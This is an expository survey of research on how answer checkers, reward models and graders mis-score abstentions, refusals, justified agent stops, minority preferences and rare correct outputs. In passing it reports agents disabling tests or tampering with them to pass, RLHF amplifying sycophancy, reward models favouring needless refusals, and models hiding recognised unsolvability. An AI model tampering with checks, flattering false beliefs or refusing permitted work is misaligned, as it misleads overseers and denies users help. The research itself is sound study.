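A model can decline a harmful request, say that a question has no answer, or stop partway through a task to ask for help or report an obstacle. Each of these can be the right action and still score as a failure. Ordinary answer checkers score every refusal as zero, and software tests fail an agent that correctly reports that it lacks permission to edit a file. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help, uses only obstacles that an agent cannot get past by searching or guessing, so asking is the right action.

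### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

When a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is correct with probability p averages p by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves this for any beliefs the model has about the answer. The paper also reports that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

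They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a confidence of 0.6 then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain.

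| Confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question, of which nine are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". If wrong answers carry no penalty, the average reward is 0.56. "I don't know" and the wrong answers all score 0, which is below that average, so GRPO makes them less likely. A penalty of 3 for each wrong answer lowers the average to −0.56, which puts "I don't know" above average, so GRPO reinforces it.

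Best-of-N has no such remedy if the scorer estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. An abstention contains no answer, so the scorer ranks it below any guess with a slight chance of being right.

### Training only on problems that have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how RLVR affects abstention. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The tests included unanswerable word problems from UMWP and unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

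Refusal rates fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

The training problems had answers, so the checker was correct to give each "I don't know" a zero. From thousands of such cases, the models learned that abstaining always scores zero, and they applied this even to questions where abstaining was the only correct response. Different training problems would therefore have helped, rather than a more accurate checker.

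Shi and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
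| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Accuracy on MATH-500 did not change for the Qwen models and fell by 3 points for Llama. The losses on AMC 2023 were larger, but that competition has only 40 problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Llama.

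The refusal rates may overstate how well the models recognize questions they can't answer. SelfAware, as used here, contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the trained models also refused factual questions they could have answered. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from needless refusals. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so some of the training rewarded refusals of problems that may have had a solution.

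The smallest model barely improved when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. A possible explanation is that it rarely wrote "I don't know" before training, so there was seldom an example to reinforce. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in puzzles where half the questions are unanswerable because a reasoning step is missing. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response is wrong, and if the model writes "Unknown" once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains one only 8% of the time. Liu and colleagues add a correct worked solution to every group, so there is always something to reinforce. This stabilised training and improved performance on both answerable and unanswerable questions, whereas ordinary GRPO struggled.

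### Abstention in larger and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about a dog's drug dose. A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

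Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a scorer, because both learned by imitating the reasoning of other models. The Tülu 3 family allows a better comparison because its developers released a copy after each training stage. Imitation and preference training improved abstention on most types of question, but RLVR then reduced it. On questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during imitation.

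The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but not say so. Similarly, the puzzle model in the previous section could still finish routes it no longer started. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing cases where the model should abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

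Telling models the penalty for errors does not seem to be enough to make them abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that stated how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 points per question, compared with zero for always abstaining.

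Some current models abstain often, though not always for the right reason. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra abstained on at most 0.2% of the questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. When the correct option was replaced with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models.

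When the correct option was available, Astra abstained on 63% of the questions and chose an option on the other 37%. Removing the correct option raised its abstention rate by 11 points, the largest increase, so fewer than a third of its choices became abstentions. Abstaining on 63% may still be reasonable if Astra did not know those answers, but a model's overall abstention rate is a poor measure of whether it can recognise a question with no correct answer.

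Abstention also depends on what information the model has. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of unanswerable questions when it worked from memory and on 71.3% when a search supplied documents. It still attempted 95% of the answerable questions, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

### How reward models rate doubt and refusal

None of these tests shows how a reward model would rank an abstention against an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder case by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five reward models tested preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer carried the phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This error is systematic because it depends on the wording. Fein and colleagues reduced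 it by removing the component of the model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) examined refusals of whole requests in training data, using about 74,500 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. In 3,466 pairs only the rejected response was a refusal, and in 2,384 only the preferred one was. Refusals therefore lost 59% of these comparisons. Many of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone is not evidence of a bias.

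Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They calculated how each training pair affected this preference, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. They used the RM-Bench benchmark, which includes a test with requests that a model should answer. This test counts a full answer as correct and a refusal as wrong, so a fall in accuracy means that the reward model prefers unnecessary refusals more often.

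| Style of the two responses | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer longer or more formatted | 96.3% | 52.2% |
| Same style | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Refusal longer or more formatted | 74.9% | 89.1% |

The 44.1-point fall in the top row came largely from 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model to answer reasonable requests, but they also reward length. Their new weights averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of the pairs had negative weights, for which the method swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so nearly 600 pairs taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points without losing the intended improvement elsewhere.

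The reward model already favored refusals before this change. When both responses had the same style, it scored an unnecessary refusal above a valid answer in 7.8% of cases, but scored an answer above a necessary refusal in only 1.4%. When the unnecessary refusal was longer or more formatted than the answer, the model scored the refusal higher in a quarter of cases.

### When refusals win too often

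A scorer tuned to prevent harm can reject valid answers for the same reason that a plain answer checker rejects valid abstentions. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request scores 1, an answer to a harmful request scores −c, and a refusal scores 0. If the request has a probability h of being harmful, answering pays only when

h < 1/(1 + c).

If one harmful answer is as bad as 19 needless refusals (c = 19), the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%. If 1,000 questions about household chemicals each have a 10% chance of a harmful purpose, refusing them all blocks about 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. That is the right choice when c is 19. If c should be only 4, the threshold is 20%, and the scorer has removed about 900 valid answers by mistake. The number of refusals that count as errors therefore depends on a judgement about harm, which is not in any answer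 key.

Rewarding "I don't know" too generously has a similar effect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model that initially got 70% of its answers right on school-level mathematics. They gave a reward of r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know". By their simplest rule, training favours answering when 0.7r is greater than b, so with r = 1 the critical value of b is 0.7. This is the same threshold as in the penalty scheme, with t equal to b/r. When b was high enough, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the test problems. If a model cannot distinguish the problems it will get right from those it will get wrong, whether it answers depends only on its average accuracy and the rewards, so a small change in the reward can move it from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing.

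A related problem appeared when two code models were rewarded for reporting bugs. A report earned the reward only if it included an input that made the program fail, so no report on a correct program could earn it. Yet a high enough reward for valid reports led both models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

Offering an option to abstain can also cause needless abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on two-choice questions they had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper concludes that they could have answered. But a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 66%. Under a penalty with t = 0.75, that model would do better to abstain on all of these questions unless it could tell which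 answers it knew. The models' explanations were less defensible than the abstentions, since they attributed at least 94.6% of the abstentions to the questions being unanswerable.

### Agents that should stop

The correct action for an agent working through a long task may be to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. In one kind of task, the agent checks whether a measuring instrument is reliable before analysing its readings. If the instrument causes too much of the variation in the readings, the analysis is invalid. Each such decision comes in two versions with different data, one where the agent should continue and one where it should stop or change course, so an agent gains nothing overall by always stopping.

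Thirteen current models made the right choice in 92% of the cases where they should have continued and in 19% of the cases where they should not have continued. The models had often seen the evidence against continuing. In 174 of the errors, the model computed the correct diagnostic value and then ran the analysis that the value ruled out.

The 19% is based on strict scoring, which counts running a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports without knowing which model had written them judged that 47% of the decisions were based on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%).

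Telling the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task had mixed effects. The top-ranked agent's accuracy on decisions to stop rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% with no such loss. Twelve of the 13 agents stayed below 50%.

Training may have contributed to this, because common ways of grading agents give no credit for stopping. Peng and colleagues classify SWE-bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench as not assessing valid stopping, and Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Both classifications are based on the benchmarks' rules and don't measure how learned graders score a justified stop.

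Suppose 16 agents attempt a task that an obstacle makes impossible by legitimate means. Fifteen keep trying and fail, and one stops and accurately reports the obstacle. A test-based scorer gives all 16 a zero, so best-of-16 picks the honest report only by luck. If one of the other agents passes the tests by tampering with them, the scorer ranks it first. A learned grader might do no better, since the graders in the OSReward study mostly erred by accepting failed runs.

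In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles, such as a read-only folder, to software repair tasks. They gave eight models 80 steps per task. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the models had enough evidence to see this in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs used all 80 steps. In about 4% of runs, the model tried something it should not have, such as disabling a test, always after it had this evidence.

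Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget to 6.7% and the share with improper actions to 0.7%. It also led some agents to give up too early. When a fault would have cleared after two failed calls, GPT-5.6 Terra handed over nine tasks without writing any repair. Its success rate on tasks with recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

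A small Qwen model rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a program that reminded it to review its options when the evidence pointed to an obstacle. If the model then asked for help, they removed the obstacle and let it continue. With the reminders, requests for help rose from 16% to 43% of blocked runs, and the share of blocked tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. A scorer that graded each run when the model asked for help would have recorded these successes as failures.

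## Studies with many human raters: minority interpretations and tastes

People's preferences are the only standard for judging a slogan, a joke or an answer to a vague request, and people disagree. A preference reward model still gives each response a single number.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the model starts out equally likely to write either response, KL-regularised training moves the odds of A against B to

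(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

At β = 1 this ratio is 1.5, so the model's answers split 60/40, like the raters. At β = 0.1 it is about 58, and the model writes B 1.7% of the time. Even a 51/49 split among raters becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 55 to 1 at β = 0.01. Best-of-N goes further and returns A whenever both responses are among the candidates. The reward model predicts the raters' split exactly, so selection alone causes the loss of B.

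Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They show that the trained model is sure to reproduce the raters' split only if β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write the two responses. If the original model wrote A nine times as often as B, the trained model would write A 93% of the time, even at β = 1. If it wrote B nine times as often, the trained model would write B 86% of the time, although most raters prefer A. The penalty therefore favours responses the original model already wrote often, whether or not most raters prefer them.

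To see how uneven the starting odds are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were less extreme. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, so a large difference in probability between two texts is only weak evidence that the model favors the opinion in one of them.

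### Training a model to match the split

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training raises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x),

and the optimum gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. With a gap of 0.41, that is exactly 60/40, whatever the original model preferred.

The unmodified method made OPT-1.3B start writing nonsense, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and the formula gives each some probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses whose probability under the original model exceeds a threshold, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

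The threshold keeps out nonsense but also excludes rare valid outputs. The method no longer penalizes a response just above the threshold for having been improbable, but it still penalizes one below it. It also matches preferences between texts rather than between ideas. If A has 30 equally good wordings and B has 10, the formula gives A 82% of the answers instead of 60%.

### What a comparison leaves out

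A reward model's input includes the request and the response but not who rated them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, mostly from high-income families. Customers from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

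Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains 3.2 points per user on average, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because each one records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

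They also prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
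| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. So a minority's favourite can win if everyone else finds it acceptable. The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional* reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training lowers the loss

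−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

for each pair in which a rater preferred a to b. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides raters should receive a large σ, and more data will not shrink it.

They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful the responses were and others how harmless. They did not tell the model which standard applied to which pair. To detect the hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. This share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for one trained on both.

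The researchers then used the predicted spread to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. They ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores instead of the mean. This reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer outscored the safe one from 32.1% to 13.4% for a second version of the model, which predicts a probability for each of several score levels. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, so the second version did slightly worse than the ordinary model when it ranked responses by the mean.

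This cautious rule is the wrong one for minority tastes. A response that divides raters, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, has a bottom-1% score of −1.83. A bland response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a bottom-1% score of −0.23, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean. A developer who wanted to keep divisive responses could instead reserve some places for those with a high upper range of scores, but that would let in harmful answers that some raters liked. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

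### Twenty-five ratings for each response

Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item, which hides how divided people are. If 40% of people prefer response B to response A, three random raters will still agree unanimously 28% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 ratings per item in a second part of their study. For each of 50 open-ended requests, raters scored 15 responses on a scale of 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings) and compared 10 pairs of responses (12,500 ratings). Even with 25 raters, if 15 prefer A, the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

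The researchers then compared the average human score for each response with scores from six reward models and two language-model judges, GPT-4o and one other. Over the 750 responses, the correlation averaged 0.330 for the reward models, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.462, and 0.305 for the judges. The probability that ordinary language models assigned to the text did about as well, at 0.361, which fits the typicality bias found in audits.

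Jiang and colleagues report that agreement drops substantially where raters disagree. In their tables, the size of the drop depends on the measure of disagreement. One measure is entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Another is the share of raters who did not choose the most common rating.

| Responses | Reward models, by entropy | Reward models, by minority share | Judges, by entropy | Judges, by minority share |
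|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.292 | 0.363 | 0.287 | 0.338 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.175 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.281 |

When disagreement is measured by entropy, the reward models' correlation falls by nearly half, to 0.175, on the 60 most disputed responses, and to about zero on the top 30. When disagreement is measured by minority share, the correlation barely changes, and on the top 30 it is 0.378, higher than on the full set. These samples are small. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.175 is about −0.08 to 0.41, which includes the value for the full set.

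The pairwise comparisons cover more items and show a clearer fall in correlation. On the 65% of pairs that divided raters most, GPT-4o's correlation with the human preferences was 0.03, down from 0.24 on all 500 pairs. The best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17. Part of this fall is built into the test, because the average preference is close to zero when raters split evenly. The pairs then differ little from one another, and more of that difference is random variation among the 25 raters.

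A similar effect appears among responses of similar quality. The reward models' correlation fell to 0.096 when the researchers picked the 40% of responses with the closest average ratings across all requests. It was 0.300, only slightly below the figure for the full set, when they picked the closest 40% within each request. The second figure is more relevant to best-of-N, which chooses among responses to the same request.

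Correlation with average ratings also doesn't show whether a scorer keeps minority favourites. If 10 raters give a poem 5 and 15 give it 1, it averages 2.6, which is lower than a dull poem that everyone rates 3. A reward model that matched the averages perfectly would always choose the dull poem, while a less accurate one might sometimes choose the divisive one. To test whether a scorer loses minority favourites, researchers would need to check how often its highest-scoring response was some rater's favourite, and which rater's.

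### Dialect and opinion

A lower score is easier to call an error when two texts have the same content in different wording. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores for texts in African American Language and matching texts in White Mainstream English, using both machine translations and texts written by people. The reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often, on average, on the African American Language texts, and frequently scored them below the mainstream versions.

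Texts written by people are better evidence than machine translations into a dialect, which may be clumsy and could score lower for that reason. The average fall in accuracy looks small, but selection depends more on whether the scorer consistently prefers one version of the same answer. If two candidates differ only in dialect, best-of-N always rejects the lower-scoring one, however small the difference in score. Whether users want a chatbot to answer in their dialect is a separate question, and Mire and colleagues treat the desired behaviour as an open ethical issue.

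Opinions are harder to test because no version is neutral. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often assigned over 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a controlled test, asking GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, and switched to B when they reversed the percentages. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single response, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

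They then had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as people of different ages, incomes and political parties. In a smaller test, they ran each pairing of simulated person and question 50 times, and 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time. The combined answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Asking the model directly to estimate the public's answers reduced the difference to 0.22.

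A scorer is only part of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured the same kind of error on artificial targets at each stage of training of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that it rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The first increase came before any preference training, and a Mistral model whose developers describe only imitation training also got worse. Sampling at a higher temperature would not restore the minority answer, since some cases required a temperature near 17 and the service allows at most 2. But the model can still describe the split, so a user can recover the minority view by asking what different people think instead of asking for one answer.

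### Ambiguous requests

The user's intention is another kind of hidden context. Take the question "How do I get to Portland by train?" and suppose that 70% of raters think of Portland, Oregon, and 30% of Portland, Maine. Each rater gives 1 point to directions for the right city alone, 0 to directions for the wrong one, 0.8 to an answer that covers both, and 0.7 to a question about which city the user means. If raters compare every pair of responses, the results are:

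| Response | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon only | 0.70 | 70% |
| Maine only | 0.30 | 30% |
| Both cities | 0.80 | 67% |
| Clarifying question | 0.70 | 33% |

The answer covering both cities has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks "Oregon only" first. Raters who thought of Oregon slightly prefer that answer because it is shorter, and their votes count as much as those of raters who find it useless. The clarifying question has the same average value as "Oregon only" but loses two-thirds of its comparisons. If only 60% of raters thought of Oregon, the answer covering both cities would rank first, so selection does not always remove the less common reading.

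The example assumes each rater notices only one reading. A rater who noticed both might well prefer the fuller answer. But Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip very unclear prompts, so a reward model trained on such data was probably trained on few examples where a clarifying question was the best response. Raters who judge a single turn also see the delay a clarifying question causes but not the better answer that follows it.

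### A reading, a taste or a mistake

Some minority ratings are not worth preserving. The 30% who choose an unusual response may have understood the request differently or have different taste, but they may also have clicked the wrong button or believed something false. A distributional reward model's output does not show which of these caused the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors as hidden context, so careless raters and divided tastes both widen the predicted spread of scores.

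Asking the same raters again distinguishes slips from settled preferences. If 20 of 100 raters choose B because everyone errs 20% of the time, only about 4 of those 20 will choose B again, whereas nearly all of them will if they have a settled preference. The second round has to come late enough that raters don't remember their first answer. Stable ratings still don't prove that the minority is right, because a person with a false belief will repeat the same mistake.

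Raters' stated reasons help with the remaining cases. "I thought the user meant Maine" points to another reading, "I like dry humour" to a taste, and "the date is wrong" to a checkable claim. Raters may invent reasons after rating, so patterns across items are also worth checking. If the people who preferred one deadpan joke also prefer others, taste is a better explanation than chance.

Experts can check factual claims, and a linguist or the person who wrote the request can say whether its wording supports a second reading. But none of them has special authority over taste, so an auditor who asked experts to decide which of two poems is better would replace the tastes of many raters with those of a few experts.

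These checks determine which lower-scored outputs count as false negatives. Ranking a valid second interpretation below a factual error is a false negative, but ranking a minority taste below a popular one is not.

### When the majority should decide

For questions with a right answer, following the majority can be much safer than following individual raters. If each of 25 raters independently recognises a dangerous drug dose 70% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If the model's answers preserved the dissenting 30% of ratings, some patients would get the wrong dose.

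The argument fails when raters share a bias. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one such bias, a preference for responses that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that best-of-N makes agreement more common whenever agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, and derive a similar condition for RLHF. In their experiments, agreeing responses often received higher rewards. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, training at β = 0.1 reduces the correction to 1.7% of answers, just as it would a minority taste. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that stops agreement from rising. To use this method, a developer has to know which requests contain a false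 belief.

On matters of taste, majority scoring has a smaller advantage. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and the system can give each user only one answer, always giving A satisfies 60%. Xiao and colleagues propose matching the split, which means giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. This satisfies 52% of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the system doesn't know which user wants which answer. Matching helps when the same user asks several times, or when many people use the answers and variety among them is valuable.

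Separate reward models for different groups or purposes can do better, provided the system knows which one applies. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of jailbreak prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A system could show the user each model's highest-scoring response. Training a model for each group requires group labels, which many datasets lack, and guessing a person's taste from their age or nationality could still favor the majority taste within each group.

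The system can ask the user instead of guessing. In the 60/40 case, asking raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to nearly 100%, so it is worthwhile if the interruption takes away less than 40% of a right answer's value. When 95% of users want the same thing, the limit is 5%, and the system should usually just answer.

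## Case records: unusual correct moves and proofs

Go and mathematics offer clear examples of unusual but correct outputs, because neither the winner of a game nor the validity of a proof depends on taste. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. According to Google's account of the match, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated chance, and AlphaGo lost that game.

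### A bonus for probable moves

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program chose its moves. A *policy network*, which corresponds to the generator, gives every legal move a probability. The developers trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in 160,000 games. The scorer combines a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a position, with the result of a fast simulated game. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

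The program explores possible continuations in many simulations. In each position, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is its prior probability from the policy network, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c was 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that are probable or that the search has seldom tried:

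| Visits to the position | Prior 3 in 10, untried | Prior 3 in 10, after 30% of the visits | Prior 1 in 10,000, untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The search tries the familiar move almost at once, and its bonus then shrinks. The rare move's bonus grows until the search tries that move. If all moves look equally good, the two bonuses become equal after about 10,000 visits, and the search tries the rare move. If the familiar moves look better by 0.2 (10 percentage points in the chance of winning), the search takes more than 160,000 visits to try the rare move.

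A low prior therefore delays a move but does not exclude it. A search that discarded every move with a prior below 1 in 1,000, much like the hard pruning in beam search, would never have considered move 37. Go also has at most 361 legal moves in any position, so the program can list them all, whereas a language model may never write a rare solution.

### How move 37 won the search

AlphaGo plays the move that its simulations have visited most, because this is less sensitive to outliers than choosing the move with the highest value. Move 37 therefore had to receive more visits than any other move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move's value must have been very high to overcome its low prior.

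The formula supports this for a short search but not for a long one. Suppose the search has divided 100,000 visits equally between a familiar move with a prior of 3 in 10 and a rare one with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The familiar move's bonus is then 0.0095 and the rare move's is almost zero, so the rare move needs a value only 0.0095 higher to match the familiar move's score. That is about half a percentage point in the chance of winning. With 10,000 visits, it needs a lead of 0.03.

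These figures use the constants of the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and the version that played Lee may have used different ones. Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a human would play the move, but the policy network was trained to predict human moves, so its prior for the move was presumably about as low. Here the scorer promoted an output to which the generator gave a very low probability.

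Silver and colleagues also had a stronger policy network, trained further by reinforcement learning. Without search, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated people. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitating network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This fits the training experiments, in which models became more accurate but tried fewer approaches.

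### How AlphaGo missed move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of its fourth game against Lee Sedol, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Lee then played move 78, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, and Lee won after 180 moves.

The low prior explains why the program might have prepared poorly for the move. If the scorer had rated all replies equally, the search would have tried Lee's reply about 10 times in 100,000 visits to the position before move 78. In a position several moves further ahead, with only 1,000 visits, it would probably not have tried such a reply at all. A few bad results hardly change an average over 100,000 simulations. The search sends more simulations to a strong reply only if the scorer rates it as strong.

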